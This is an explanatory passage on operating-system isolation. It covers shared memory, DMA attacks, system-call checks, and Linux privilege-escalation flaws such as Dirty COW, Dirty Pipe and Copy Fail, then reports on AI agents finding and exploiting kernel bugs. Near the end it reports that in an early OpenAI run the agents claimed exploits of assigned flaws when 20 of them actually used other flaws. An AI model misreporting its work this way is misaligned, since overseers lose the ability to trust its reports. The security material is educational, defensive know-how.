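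None of these features fixes the bug that corrupted the pointer, and they can miss user data that the kernel reaches through a different address. Kemerlis and colleagues point out that the kernel and its processes still share memory implicitly. Linux maps physical memory directly into a region of kernel addresses, so that it can find the data for any physical address with simple arithmetic. A page that belongs to a process can therefore have two virtual addresses, one in the process's part of the address space and one in the kernel's. SMEP and SMAP check the user/supervisor bit for the address that the kernel uses. If a corrupted pointer contains the kernel's address for the page, that bit is 0 and neither feature blocks the access, even though the attacker controls the page's contents.

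### Memory that processes share on purpose

Page tables can also connect processes. If the kernel puts the same physical page in two tables, each process can read what the other writes there. In Harvard's toy machine, "chirp" is on such a page. Programs use shared memory to exchange large amounts of data without copying it, as when one browser process draws a web page and another puts it on the screen. The two processes can have different permissions, so one may be able to write to the page and the other only to read it. Programs that read shared memory have to be written to allow for its contents changing at any moment, even between checking a value and using it.

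The kernel automatically shares a great deal of memory between processes. It keeps copies of file contents in memory, in the page cache, because reading from a disk is slow. When two people run the same program, the kernel loads its code into the page cache once and maps the same physical pages into both processes. The address 0x401234 is a typical location for program code on Linux. The editor and the mail program reached different physical memory at that address because they were different programs, but two copies of the editor would very likely reach the same page.

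This is safe as long as nobody can write to the shared copy without permission. The kernel marks program code as read-only in the page tables. If a process has a writable private mapping of a file, its first write to a page causes a page fault, and the kernel gives it a separate copy of that page (copy-on-write). However, the kernel itself can write to the page cache, and page tables do not stop it from doing so by mistake on behalf of a process that is only allowed to read the file. Some of the most serious Linux flaws have been of this kind, because a change to one cached page affects every process that uses the file.

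Debuggers need a different exception because they have to stop a program and inspect its memory from another process. On Linux, the ptrace system call lets one process read and change another's memory and registers. The traditional rule permits this if both processes belong to the same user, unless the target has gained extra rights, for example by running as root. Windows has functions for reading and writing another process's memory, which also depend on the caller's rights.

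The debugger's page table still contains none of the other process's private pages. The kernel looks up the data in that process's table and copies it to the debugger. Premise 2 therefore still holds, but separate address spaces may offer little protection between two programs in the same account. Under the traditional rule, a game could read a password manager's passwords even though the two are separate processes. Linux has an optional security module called Yama that can limit ptrace to programs the debugger started, or allow only administrators to use it. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, applies the first limit by default.

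### Devices that bypass the page tables

A network card writes incoming packets to memory itself, which is called direct memory access (DMA), because it may receive tens of millions of packets per second and the processor would waste a lot of time copying each one. The card's driver, the part of the kernel that controls it, gives it a list of physical addresses and lengths, and the card fills those areas as packets arrive. Storage and graphics devices work similarly.

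The processor does not make these accesses, so they do not go through its page tables. Without some other control, a device can read or overwrite any part of memory, including the kernel and the page tables. Premise 2 remains true, since it concerns accesses by processes, but a process that could control such a device could reach any memory without violating it. The kernel already keeps processes from controlling devices directly, but drivers must also check any address a process supplies before passing it to a device. The device itself must also be trustworthy. In the early 2000s attackers began to use Firewire, a connector for external devices that allowed DMA, to extract passwords and encryption keys from computers they could plug something into.

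The hardware remedy is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between the devices and main memory. It does for devices roughly what page tables do for processes. The kernel gives the device virtual addresses. The IOMMU translates them using tables that the kernel controls, and it blocks any access that the tables do not allow. Each device can have its own table. The IOMMU also has a cache of translations, which has the same problem of outdated entries.

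In *Thunderclap*, a 2019 conference paper, Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues tested how well this worked in practice. They used a programmable chip to build a device that behaved like a working Intel network card but could also make hostile memory accesses, then attached it to laptops, desktops and servers.

Of the operating systems surveyed, only macOS turned on the IOMMU by default. Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 did not use it at all, which left all of memory open to the device. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 had a formal security certification but left the IOMMU off unless somebody configured it.

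Turning it on was not enough either. macOS used one table for all devices, so memory that it opened to one device was open to the others. The fake network card could read the unencrypted contents of virtual private network (VPN) traffic passing through the computer's real network card.

Another weakness came from the size of a page. macOS kept network data in 256-byte blocks, 16 to a 4 KB page. Some blocks also contained the address of a function that the kernel would call when it had finished with the data. The IOMMU grants access to whole pages, so giving the card access to a packet also gave it access to any such address on the same page. The researchers changed one of these addresses and obtained a root command prompt. Page tables also set permissions for whole pages, so a kernel must not put its own data on a page that a process can write to.

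Apple, Microsoft and Intel issued security updates that addressed some of these problems. In 2018, Microsoft announced a feature that uses the IOMMU to protect against hostile Thunderbolt devices. At first it covered only computers that shipped with a new version of Windows 10 and older ones whose manufacturers updated the firmware. In *Thunderclap*, a later lecture about the same research, Watson (2025) adds that it also led to changes in the USB 4 specification.

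Markettos and colleagues compare the memory that drivers share with devices to the system-call interface. In both cases, the kernel has to allow some communication despite the isolation and handle data from a source it cannot trust. Kernel developers had hardened the system-call code over decades of attacks. Thousands of device drivers, by contrast, dated from a time when developers assumed mutual trust between the kernel and its devices.

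## System calls: how a process asks the kernel to act

A process cannot read a file by itself, because the processor blocks it from running the instructions that control a disk and the page tables keep it out of the kernel's memory. It has to make a system call, which switches the processor to kernel mode at an entry point the kernel has fixed. Premise 3 of the isolation argument is that a process can enter kernel mode only at such points. A file read on x86-64 Linux shows how this works and where the checks of premise 4 begin.

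### One file read, step by step

Suppose a text editor has already opened a file. When it did so, the kernel checked the user's permissions and gave the editor a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file in later requests. To get the contents, the editor calls `read()`. This is an ordinary function in the C library, a collection of standard code that most programs use. As freeCodeCamp's *How a system call actually works in Linux* explains for the similar function `write()`, the library function makes the system call on the program's behalf. It first loads a call number and the arguments into registers:

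| Register | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RAX | 0 | The number of the read call |
| RDI | 3 | The file descriptor |
| RSI | 0x602000 | The address of the editor's buffer, where the data should go |
| RDX | 4,096 | The largest number of bytes to read |

The function then executes the SYSCALL instruction.

1. The processor saves the address of the next instruction in RCX and the flags in R11. It sets the privilege level to 0 and jumps to the address in a special register, IA32_LSTAR, which Linux filled in while starting. According to the reference page *SYSCALL*, it also clears whichever flags the kernel has listed in another register. Linux uses this to mask interrupts and to clear the flag that suspends SMAP.
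2. SYSCALL leaves the stack pointer alone, so it still has the editor's value. The kernel puts this value aside, switches to its own page table if page-table isolation is in use, and loads the address of its own stack. It saves the editor's registers there.
3. The kernel looks up the call number in a table that, as a textbook from James Madison University describes, matches each number with a kernel routine. This routine is the call's handler. If the table has no such number, the editor gets an error.
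4. The handler checks that descriptor 3 refers to an open file, that the editor opened it for reading, and that the buffer lies in the editor's part of the address space.
5. The handler finds the data in the page cache, or reads it from the disk first, and copies up to 4,096 bytes into the buffer.
6. The kernel puts the number of bytes copied in RAX, restores the other registers and switches back to the editor's page table. It then executes SYSRET, which returns the processor to level 3 at the address in RCX.

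The kernel switches stacks in step 2 because the editor could have put any number in the stack pointer. If the kernel saved its working data at that address, it might overwrite its own memory or leave the data where another of the editor's threads could alter it.

The handler in step 4 does not normally check the file's permissions again. In Linux 5.7, it checks a record of how the process opened the file (code reproduced on a page at the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics). Under the ordinary permission rules, a process can therefore keep reading through a descriptor after the file's owner has withdrawn access. The descriptor is a right that the kernel has granted, so the kernel has to keep one process from using another's descriptors. It looks up the number in the caller's own table of open files, so descriptor 3 can refer to different files in different processes.

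### Why a process cannot choose another entrance

The SYSCALL instruction doesn't take a destination address as an argument. The processor jumps to the address in the IA32_LSTAR register, which only code at privilege level 0 can write to. The Linux source file *entry.S* (Torvalds, Kleen and Machek) describes the routine at that address as the only entry point for 64-bit system calls. 32-bit programs have separate entry points, and faults and interrupts enter through the interrupt table, but the kernel chooses all of these addresses too.

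A process cannot gain kernel privileges by making an ordinary jump into kernel code. In an example from Harvard, a program calls the address 0xffffffff80000100, in the kernel's half of the address space, and crashes because its page table does not let user-mode code use that page. Even if the kernel had opened the page to user mode by mistake, the jump would leave the privilege level in CS at 3, and the first privileged instruction would cause a fault.

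Premise 3 depends on premises 1 and 2. DemoOS, Harvard's toy operating system, did not protect kernel memory at first, so Eve, the hostile program from the timer example, could write to it. Eve replaced the start of the system call entry code with an endless loop. The processor still entered the kernel at the address the kernel had chosen, but the next system call by any program hung the machine.

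### Every argument is hostile input

A process that enters the kernel properly can still pass it any values, including an invalid system call number. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia call for "exceptional care" in handlers for this reason. The kernel cannot rely on checks made in the C library, because a process does not have to use that library.

Notes from Stony Brook University start the checks for a read call with the file descriptor, which could be negative, refer to a file the process has since closed, or refer to one opened only for writing. For other calls, the kernel must check the caller. The Linux kernel documentation requires any new call with privileged functions to test for a capability, one of the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority.

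Handlers typically check all their arguments and copy in any memory they need from the process, as drysdale noted in *Calling syscalls from the kernel* (2014), a comment on the Linux news site LWN. This would be wasteful for requests from the kernel itself, so kernel code more often calls an inner function that the system call wraps. This saves time, but a programmer who adds a new route to the inner function has to repeat any checks that the wrapper made.

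#### A pointer to the kernel's own memory

DemoOS's developers had protected kernel memory from direct writes, but a process could still overwrite it through a system call. The call copied the system's name into a buffer at an address the caller supplied, and the kernel did not check that address. The process Eve passed the address of the system call entry code, so the kernel wrote the name over its own instructions and the whole machine crashed.

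Page tables did not prevent this because the kernel made the write, and the kernel is allowed to write to its own memory. SMAP would not have helped either, since it blocks the kernel's accidental access to user pages and this was a kernel page. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a program that lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act on its behalf. Eve later used the same call more selectively, overwriting the kernel's record of Alice. This crashed Alice and left Eve as the only user program running.

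The same omission in a call that writes to a file would let a process read kernel memory. The process would pass a kernel address as the source of the data, and the kernel would copy the contents of that memory into a file the process could open.

Linux uses a check called `access_ok` to prevent this. As IBM describes, the kernel gives it the start of the memory block that the kernel is about to access. The check also needs the size, because a block can begin in the process's part of the address space and run past the end. On x86-64 the check is fast because user and kernel addresses are in separate halves of the address space. `access_ok` doesn't check whether the process has any memory at the address. If the address is bad, the copy causes a page fault, and the kernel returns an error to the process.

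An address supplied by a process can be dangerous even if the kernel does not write to it. DemoOS had a system call that gave a process a new page of memory at an address of its choice. According to Harvard's notes, Eve could ask for the page that held the system call entry code. The kernel would change only Eve's page table, so other programs would be unaffected. But the next time Eve made a system call, the processor would run Eve's instructions at the entry point with level 0 privileges.

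#### An argument that changes after the check

A handler can check the right value and still use the wrong one. Suppose a system call takes the address of a message in the process's memory. The message begins with its own length, and the handler has a 64-byte buffer to copy it into. The process has two threads, which run at the same time on different processor cores and share the same memory:

| Order | First thread, in the kernel | Second thread, in user mode |
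|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the length, 16, and accepts it because it is below 64 | |
| 2 | | Changes the length to 4,000 |
| 3 | Reads the length again and copies 4,000 bytes | |

The last 3,936 bytes overwrite whatever follows the buffer in kernel memory. Programmers call this bug a double fetch. Reviewers can easily miss it because the handler contains the correct check and works whenever nothing else changes the message.

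The handler should read the length once into kernel memory, then check and use only that copy, so that a second thread cannot change the value between the check and the use. Arguments in registers do not have this problem because the entry code has already saved them on the kernel's stack, where the second thread cannot reach them. The handler can therefore check the read call's count of 4,096 in place, but a longer argument, such as a file name, is passed in memory and must be copied first. For the same reason, system call filters can inspect the registers but cannot safely judge the data a pointer refers to.

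### Leaks through uncleared memory

Data leaving the kernel needs care too, because the kernel constantly reuses its memory. Suppose a handler returns a record with a 1-byte field followed by an 8-byte field. The compiler usually places an 8-byte field at an address divisible by 8, so it leaves a 7-byte gap after the first field, and the record occupies 16 bytes. If the handler fills in both fields and copies the whole record to the process, it sends the 9 bytes it filled in along with 7 bytes left over from the kernel's previous use of that memory.

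Those bytes might be data that the kernel was handling for another process, or part of a kernel address, which would help an attacker find a kernel placed at an unpredictable location. Seven bytes is not much, but a process can usually repeat the call as often as it likes. The process has written nothing out of bounds and its arguments may all be valid, so none of the checks above would stop it. A field that the handler fills in only in some cases causes the same problem.

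Copies into the kernel can cause leaks too. Suppose a process asks the kernel to copy 100 bytes from the process's buffer, but only the first 60 are readable. Unless the kernel clears them, the last 40 bytes of its own buffer would keep their old contents, and a later call might return them. According to a comment in a Linux kernel header, the standard function for such copies, `copy_from_user`, fills those bytes with zeros. The lower-level functions do not, so code that uses them must handle the uncopied bytes itself.

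The simplest remedy is to clear a record before filling it in. Linux can also erase the part of the kernel stack that a call has used. Torvalds and colleagues' code does this just before returning to the process. This removes data left by earlier calls, but not data that the kernel left on the stack earlier in the same call.

### The SYSRET flaw

A flaw disclosed in June 2012 affected the return from the kernel to user space. Xen Project's *The Intel SYSRET privilege escalation* traces it to a small difference in how AMD and Intel processors implement the SYSRET instruction. AMD had defined the instruction as part of x86-64, and Intel implemented it in processors meant to be compatible.

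SYSRET takes its return address from RCX, which can contain any 64-bit number. If this address is in the gap between the two blocks of valid addresses, the processor raises a general protection fault. AMD processors return to user mode before raising the fault. Intel processors check the address first, so the fault occurs while they are still in kernel mode.

The order matters because it determines which stack the processor uses when it handles the fault. The processor loads a stack pointer that the kernel has chosen if the fault comes from user mode, but keeps the current one if it comes from kernel mode, so that the kernel can handle a fault in its own code and then continue. By the time the kernel executes SYSRET, it has already restored the process's stack pointer. A process that could cause a return to an invalid address could therefore make an Intel processor write its record of the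 fault to a kernel address that the process chose.

An attacker could use this to take control of the kernel. The administrator of one virtual machine could take over the Xen hypervisor and, with it, the other virtual machines on the computer. Ubuntu's *CVE-2012-0217* (2012) lists FreeBSD, NetBSD, Solaris, Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 among the other affected systems. Apple's and OpenBSD's systems were unaffected, according to CERT Coordination Center's *SYSRET 64-bit operating system privilege escalation vulnerability on Intel CPU hardware* (2012). VMware's hypervisor was unaffected because it did not use the SYSRET instruction.

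Linux had fixed the problem in 2006. The public description of that fix mentioned bad return addresses on Intel processors but presented the problem as a Linux flaw, and Xen Project thinks this is why other developers paid little attention. The Linux versions that Red Hat shipped at the time had a second safeguard. Red Hat's *CVE-2012-0217* explains that these versions kept an unused page between the end of the process's addresses and the start of the gap. A system call at the very top of a process's memory therefore could not return to the first invalid address.

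Intel told the CERT Coordination Center that this was a software problem, because its processors behaved as its manual documented. By that account, premise 5 held throughout. Xen Project accepted that the manual was accurate but thought Intel had made a mistake in the specification, because so many independent groups of developers had made the same error. It was still unsafe to follow AMD's manual on an Intel processor.

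Premise 3 also held if it concerns only addresses. The fault correctly led to a routine that the kernel had registered in the interrupt table, but the kernel no longer controlled the stack on which that routine would run. A safe entry point has to determine the stack and the privilege level as well as the address of the first instruction.

Xen's developers added a check for invalid return addresses. When Xen finds one, it uses IRET, an older and slower instruction that handles it correctly. Linux also uses IRET whenever a process might have changed the saved registers. In a comment, Torvalds and colleagues blame SYSRET's trouble with invalid addresses on bugs in both AMD's and Intel's processors.

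### The cost of a crossing

Early x86 systems handled system calls like interrupts, using INT to enter the kernel and IRET to leave. AMD and Intel each found, according to Xen Project, that this significantly slowed programs that made many calls, so each designed a faster pair of instructions. AMD's pair, SYSCALL and SYSRET, is faster because the processor saves only the return address and the flags, in registers. This leaves the kernel responsible for the rest, including the stack pointer.

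Kernels have since had to add some work back to system calls. To counter hardware flaws, the current Linux entry code can switch page tables, clear the processor's record of recent branches on entering the kernel, and clear some of the processor's internal buffers before returning to the process. The time a crossing takes therefore depends on the processor and on which of these protections the kernel needs. It is usually well under a microsecond, not counting the work that the process asked for.

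A single system call takes little time, but a program can make many of them. Reading a 1 MB file one byte at a time takes 1,048,576 calls, while reading it in blocks of 4,096 bytes takes 256. If each crossing into the kernel and back took 200 nanoseconds, the crossings would take about a fifth of a second with the first method and about 51 microseconds with the second. This is why the C library usually reads ahead and returns bytes from its own buffer.

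Some requests don't require entering the kernel. Programs read the time so often that Linux places a small piece of kernel-supplied code, the vDSO, in each process's address space. This code normally calculates the time in user mode from data that the kernel updates on a shared page, and it makes a system call only as a fallback. This is safe because the process can only read that page and the time is not secret.

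### Shared request queues

A busy database or web server must go through the kernel for input and output, but it can submit many requests in one system call. io_uring, added to Linux in 2019, does this with two queues in memory that the process and the kernel share. The process writes requests into one queue, such as "read 4,096 bytes from descriptor 3 into this buffer", and the kernel puts the results in the other. In another mode, a kernel thread polls the request queue, so the process can submit work for long periods without making a system call.

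Requests placed in a shared queue need the same checks as ordinary system calls, but in some ways they are harder to check. The process can change the queue's memory at any moment, so the kernel must read each value only once. When a kernel thread carries out a request later, it must apply the rights of the process that made the request, although that process may already have closed the file or ended.

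Google pays researchers who demonstrate how to take control of the Linux kernel. In June 2023, Google (2023) reported on 42 such submissions. Over the previous year, 60% of them had used flaws in io_uring. The program had paid out $1.8 million since it began, about $1 million of it for io_uring flaws. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences used an io_uring flaw.

These figures are good evidence of where an attack was easiest, but they do not mean that io_uring contained 60% of the kernel's flaws. Researchers who are paid per success look where they expect to find one, and a few early successes can draw others to the same code. Attackers have the same incentive to look for the easiest target. Google acknowledged that io_uring made programs faster and that its developers fixed security problems promptly. But it objected that the code was fairly new and still changing,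 and that it had severe flaws that gave attackers powerful ways to extend an attack. It considered io_uring safe only for use by trusted components.

The restrictions varied by product. Koczka (2023), in *Re*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, answered questions about the announcement, which listed them as follows:

- On its production servers and in ChromeOS, Google had disabled io_uring.
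- On Android, a system call filter kept apps from using it, and Google planned to limit it to a few system processes.
- For GKE Autopilot, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's cloud, Google was still investigating whether to disable it by default.

One subscriber asked whether the Android filter had failed, since researchers had used an io_uring flaw to attack a Pixel 7 phone. Koczka, who worked on the reward program, thought it had not. The filter covered apps but not Android's system services, so in his personal view a malicious app would first have to take over one of those services. The filter had made the flaw harder to reach, but the faulty code was still in the kernel, and programs outside the filter could still reach it.

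Linux still includes io_uring, but not every system lets unprivileged processes use it. Since kernel version 6.6, administrators have been able to disable it for all processes or restrict it to privileged processes and processes in a chosen group. Red Hat Enterprise Linux has disabled it by default since version 9.3, while Ubuntu leaves it enabled, according to trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls Your auditd Rules Watch*.

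## Flaws in kernel code: how an unprivileged process takes control

Premise 4 of the isolation argument is that kernel code grants its callers only what they are entitled to. All loaded kernel code shares one privilege level and one address space, so a single error anywhere in it can make this premise false. For example, a process that can make the code for an obscure network protocol write to the wrong memory address may be able to change the kernel's record of which user each process belongs to.

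Linux has over 40 million lines of source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. No machine runs all of it, because much of it supports devices or processors that the machine doesn't have, and many features are in modules that Linux loads only when needed. Sometimes an unprivileged process can cause a module to load just by requesting the feature.

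Isolation depends on the attack surface, the code that an unprivileged process can cause to run with more privilege than its own. When OpenAI searched Linux for flaws in October 2026, its AI agents selected about 7% of the code as relevant to security and within reach of ordinary users. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* puts this at about 2.8 million lines. At the rate of 1 to 6 bugs per 1,000 lines that Bos cites, those lines would contain 2,800 to 16,800 bugs.

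### How kernel code goes wrong

The kernel sets aside memory for records, such as those for open files or network sessions, and frees it when the records are no longer needed. In a use-after-free bug, one part of the kernel uses the address of a record that another part has freed. The memory at that address may now contain something else, and an attacker who can influence what goes there can make the kernel treat the attacker's data as the old record.

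A race condition is a bug whose effect depends on which of two concurrent operations happens first. The double fetch described earlier is an example. Testers easily miss races because the code works correctly almost every time, but an attacker can keep trying until the timing is right.

Code with a logic error does something it should not, even if it uses only valid memory and does not depend on timing. The programmer may have forgotten a permission check, or written an optimization that is safe only under conditions that nothing enforces. Tools that detect memory misuse can miss these errors because each read and write looks legitimate.

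One bug can belong to more than one of these classes. In 2025 a researcher found a flaw in ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. When a client logged off, the kernel freed a record that a thread serving another connection could still be using, as Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* describes. This use-after-free was also a race condition, because it happened only if the two threads ran in a particular order.

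### From one wrong write to root

The kernel records each process's credentials, including its user's identification number. Root's number is 0. If a flaw lets an attacker change the number for their own process from 1000 to 0, the kernel treats that process as root from then on. The permission checks still work, but they use the false number, so the kernel will open any file for the process and may load new kernel code at its request.

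An attacker can also become root through the page cache, the kernel's shared copy of file contents. Some programs need root's rights for tasks such as changing a password, so they run with those rights no matter who starts them. An attacker who can alter the cached copy of such a program can run their own instructions as root.

In both cases the attacker's process stays at privilege level 3, uses its own page table and enters the kernel only at the proper entry points. Premises 1 to 3 hold throughout. SMEP does not prevent these attacks, because the kernel never runs code from a user page.

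Many kernel bugs are much less useful to an attacker. A faulty write may only crash the machine if the attacker cannot choose its location or contents. Other flaws reveal kernel memory without changing it. Kernels have defences that make many memory bugs harder to exploit. The most convenient flaws for an attacker need no kernel address and no lucky timing.

### Copy Fail and the flaws before it

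Several serious Linux flaws have let a process change the cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read. Dirty COW, which became public in October 2016, was a race condition in copy-on-write. The kernel gave the writing process its own copy of the page, but if another thread discarded that copy at the wrong moment, the write could go to the shared page instead. The bug had been in Linux since 2007.

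Dirty Pipe followed in March 2022. A pipe is a channel that carries data from one process to another. To save copying, the kernel can place a cached page of a file in a pipe. A flag in the pipe's records shows whether the kernel may add more data to the same page. In versions released since 2020, the kernel did not clear this flag when it reused a record, so a leftover value could make the kernel add a process's data to a file's cached page. Like the leaks in the previous section, the flaw came from uncleared memory, but it let a process overwrite data it should only have been able to read.

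Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which became public in April 2026, was a logic error in the kernel's encryption routines. In 2017 developers made one part of this code faster by having it write its output over its input instead of in separate memory. But the input could include cached pages of a file that the process had no right to change, so those pages could end up on the list of memory the code could write to. One encryption scheme, authencesn, then wrote four bytes to those pages.

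A flaw in Linux's cryptographic code let an unprivileged process put four bytes of its choice into the cached copy of any file it could read, according to a statement by the security company Theori in SoylentNews' *Linux cryptographic code flaw offers fast route to root*. Page tables kept the process from writing to that copy directly, but the kernel made the write through its own writable mapping of the same memory.

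The change did not reach the file on disk, so security tools that watch for file changes did not detect it, and it disappeared when the machine restarted. Copy Fail also did not require winning a race condition or knowing any kernel memory addresses. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the finders' own page, describes a 732-byte script that worked unmodified on four Linux distributions, from Ubuntu, Amazon, Red Hat and SUSE. It also reports that practically every mainstream distribution since 2017 was affected, because nearly all of them enable the encryption interface by default.

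The fix undid the 2017 optimization. Red Hat first planned to delay the fix, then decided to release it promptly. Attackers have since used the flaw, according to UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*.

Within weeks Hyunwoo Kim found Dirty Frag in the same area of the kernel. The Record attributes it to the same design flaw in how Linux manages files in memory. In both Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail, the kernel passed along a cached page to avoid copying its contents, and code that later handled the page wrote to it. The page cache depends on all code that handles such a page treating it as read-only when it should.

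Kernel developers dispute some of the alarm over these flaws. In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, called the recent ones "very minor" because few systems now have untrusted users. He saw no real increase in bug fixes at the time, and thought people had just become keener to name bugs and publish exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

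He is right that few people now share a computer with strangers who have their own accounts, but many machines still run strangers' code. Xint Code says the systems that most urgently need the fix include build servers that test outside contributions, cloud services that run customers' programs, and sandboxes for AI agents. It ranks single-user laptops lowest, but adds that any malicious code already running on one could gain root access.

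### How long flaws survive

Copy Fail and Dirty COW each went unfixed for about nine years, and some kernel bugs last much longer. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's programming agent to find several flaws in Linux that attackers could reach over a network. One had been there for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Carlini said he had never found a flaw of this type in the kernel before.

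A bug can also be harmless for years and then become dangerous because of a change elsewhere. SecPod traces the history of OVSwrap, a flaw in the kernel's software for switching network traffic between virtual machines. The code stored a length in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535, so a length of 70,000 would become 4,464. This mistake was in Linux for about 13 years, but attackers could not use it until March 2025, when a developer removed a separate limit that had kept the data below 32 KB.

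The flaw depended on both the 2025 change, which removed a size limit, and the old code, which had a field that was large enough only while that limit was in place. A reviewer who read just one of them could easily have missed it. This is one reason why a kernel's long record of safe use is weak evidence that its next version will be safe.

### AI models join the search

In 2025 Sean Heelan was checking ksmbd for flaws by hand when he decided to try o3, an OpenAI model, on the same code. Heelan explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he gave the model no tools or surrounding software, only about 12,000 lines of source code that handle clients' commands. It identified the logoff flaw described above.

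The search was unreliable. Heelan had already found a different ksmbd flaw, in its Kerberos login code, and used it to test the models. According to Beebom, o3 found that flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. A single run that found no flaw was therefore very weak evidence that the code was sound. An attacker, however, can tolerate 92 failed runs if checking the other eight takes little effort.

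By the spring of 2026, checking suspected bugs had become harder than finding them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Carlini had several hundred kernel crashes he had not had time to validate, and that he held them back to avoid burdening the kernel's maintainers. One programmer doing similar work put his false-alarm rate below 20%. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, pointed out that a second model could often remove false alarms by trying to reproduce each bug before a person looked at it.

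In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write working exploits for flaws that were known but not yet widely patched. The model had also found many new flaws in a range of software. Anthropic withheld nearly all the details because over 99% of the new flaws still had no patch.

OpenAI then published a series of results for Linux. Each counts exploits that let an ordinary user become root:

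| Run | Model | Root exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 |

The July and October runs used the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), so their figures are the easiest to compare. The October model exploited almost six times as many flaws. Infobae points out that developers had spent the three months in between strengthening the code, so the July search must have missed many flaws.

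### The October run

OpenAI published an account of the October run on 4 November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes it in the most detail. OpenAI used the latest Linux kernel, and its target machines ran the ordinary desktop version of a common Linux distribution. The work went through these stages:

1. One group of AI agents selected the roughly 7% of the code that ordinary users could reach and that mattered for security.
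2. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724 of them, or 74.7%, in 30 hours.
4. Agents wrote exploits for the most promising bugs and tested them with the distribution's standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaks. Some exploits used the same flaw, and grouping them left 948 distinct flaws that could give root.
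5. The system wrote a patch for each of the 948. Security researchers reviewed the exploits, patches and severity ratings before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of the bugs that the agents could not reproduce came from a mistaken analysis by the model. Punto Informatico calls these bugs false positives, which may be too harsh, because a bug may be real but need hardware or timing that the test machine could not provide.

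The 1,724 reproduced bugs amount to about 0.6 per 1,000 lines examined. This is a little below the range that Bos cites for good programmers' code, so the number is not surprising for software of this size. It is striking that more than half of the bugs could be used to gain root access.

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, OpenAI's charge for using its models, or about $1,280 per flaw. That excludes the time people spent reviewing the results. OpenAI valued the whole set at $18.9 million to $66.3 million, based on prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests had paid for one such exploit. This valuation is hypothetical, because the prizes were high when such exploits were rare and nobody would pay as much for each of 948.

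#### The hardened kernel

OpenAI also ran the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, the target in Google's reward program for Linux exploits. Its kernel has extra protections and a smaller attack surface. The agents produced 21 root exploits and 25 demonstrations of leaks in 112 hours, at a cost of $32,936. By then, Google's program had accepted 26 root exploits for previously unknown flaws in 2026. OpenAI estimated that its 21 would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them.

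The main run, on the desktop system, produced 948 exploits and the run on the hardened kernel produced 21, but OpenAI spent about 37 times as much on the main run. An exploit cost about $1,570 on the hardened kernel, only around a fifth more than on the desktop system. The two runs differed in too many ways for this difference to measure the protections, and the agents might have run out of flaws in the hardened kernel if they had continued.

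### How far to trust the numbers

The press reports all take these totals from OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in them. It launched GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the run, on 5 November, the day after publishing the results. TechRadar said the account read like guerrilla marketing but the results were too important to ignore. OpenAI showed outside specialists ten exploitation techniques that it believed were new, and the specialists had not seen them before. This supports the claim that the techniques are new, but it does not confirm the count of 948.

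In an early run, the agents reported 200 root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of these used a different, unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. The error matters for counting flaws and testing patches, since a patch for the assigned flaw would not stop these exploits. It is less reassuring about the boundary, because the agents still became root in all 20 cases.

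Some of the 948 flaws were already known. When OpenAI finished the scan and its manual analysis after ten days, maintainers had fixed 61 of them in the main version of Linux and were preparing patches for 43. Another 299 had already been publicly reported and discussed. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports 588 previously unknown flaws, which is the total minus the 61 and the 299.

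Other people were finding many of the same flaws at about the same time, which reduces OpenAI's contribution. It also suggests that attackers could find them, because they can search the same public source code. The patches the system wrote are only proposals, as Infobae notes, and the flawed code stays in use until maintainers accept a fix and administrators install it. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings by early November.

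### Why CVE counts overstate the danger

Software flaws are usually counted by CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 CVEs each, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). The number rose to around 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2.

Most kernel CVEs don't give an attacker root access. The kernel project has assigned its own CVE numbers since February 2024, and it gives one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. The project reasons that nearly any kernel bug could prove exploitable, and that developers often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it. A CVE may therefore describe a bug that only crashes the machine, that only root can trigger, or that is in a driver for a device few people own. According to TechSpot, the vast majority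 are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

In a message published by Openwall (2026), a kernel developer at CIQ, which distributes a version of Linux, complains that severity scores rarely show which kernel flaws matter in practice. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10, which did not make it stand out. The developer had used a language model to sort through all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July. The message is dated 24 July, so about 20 were published each day.

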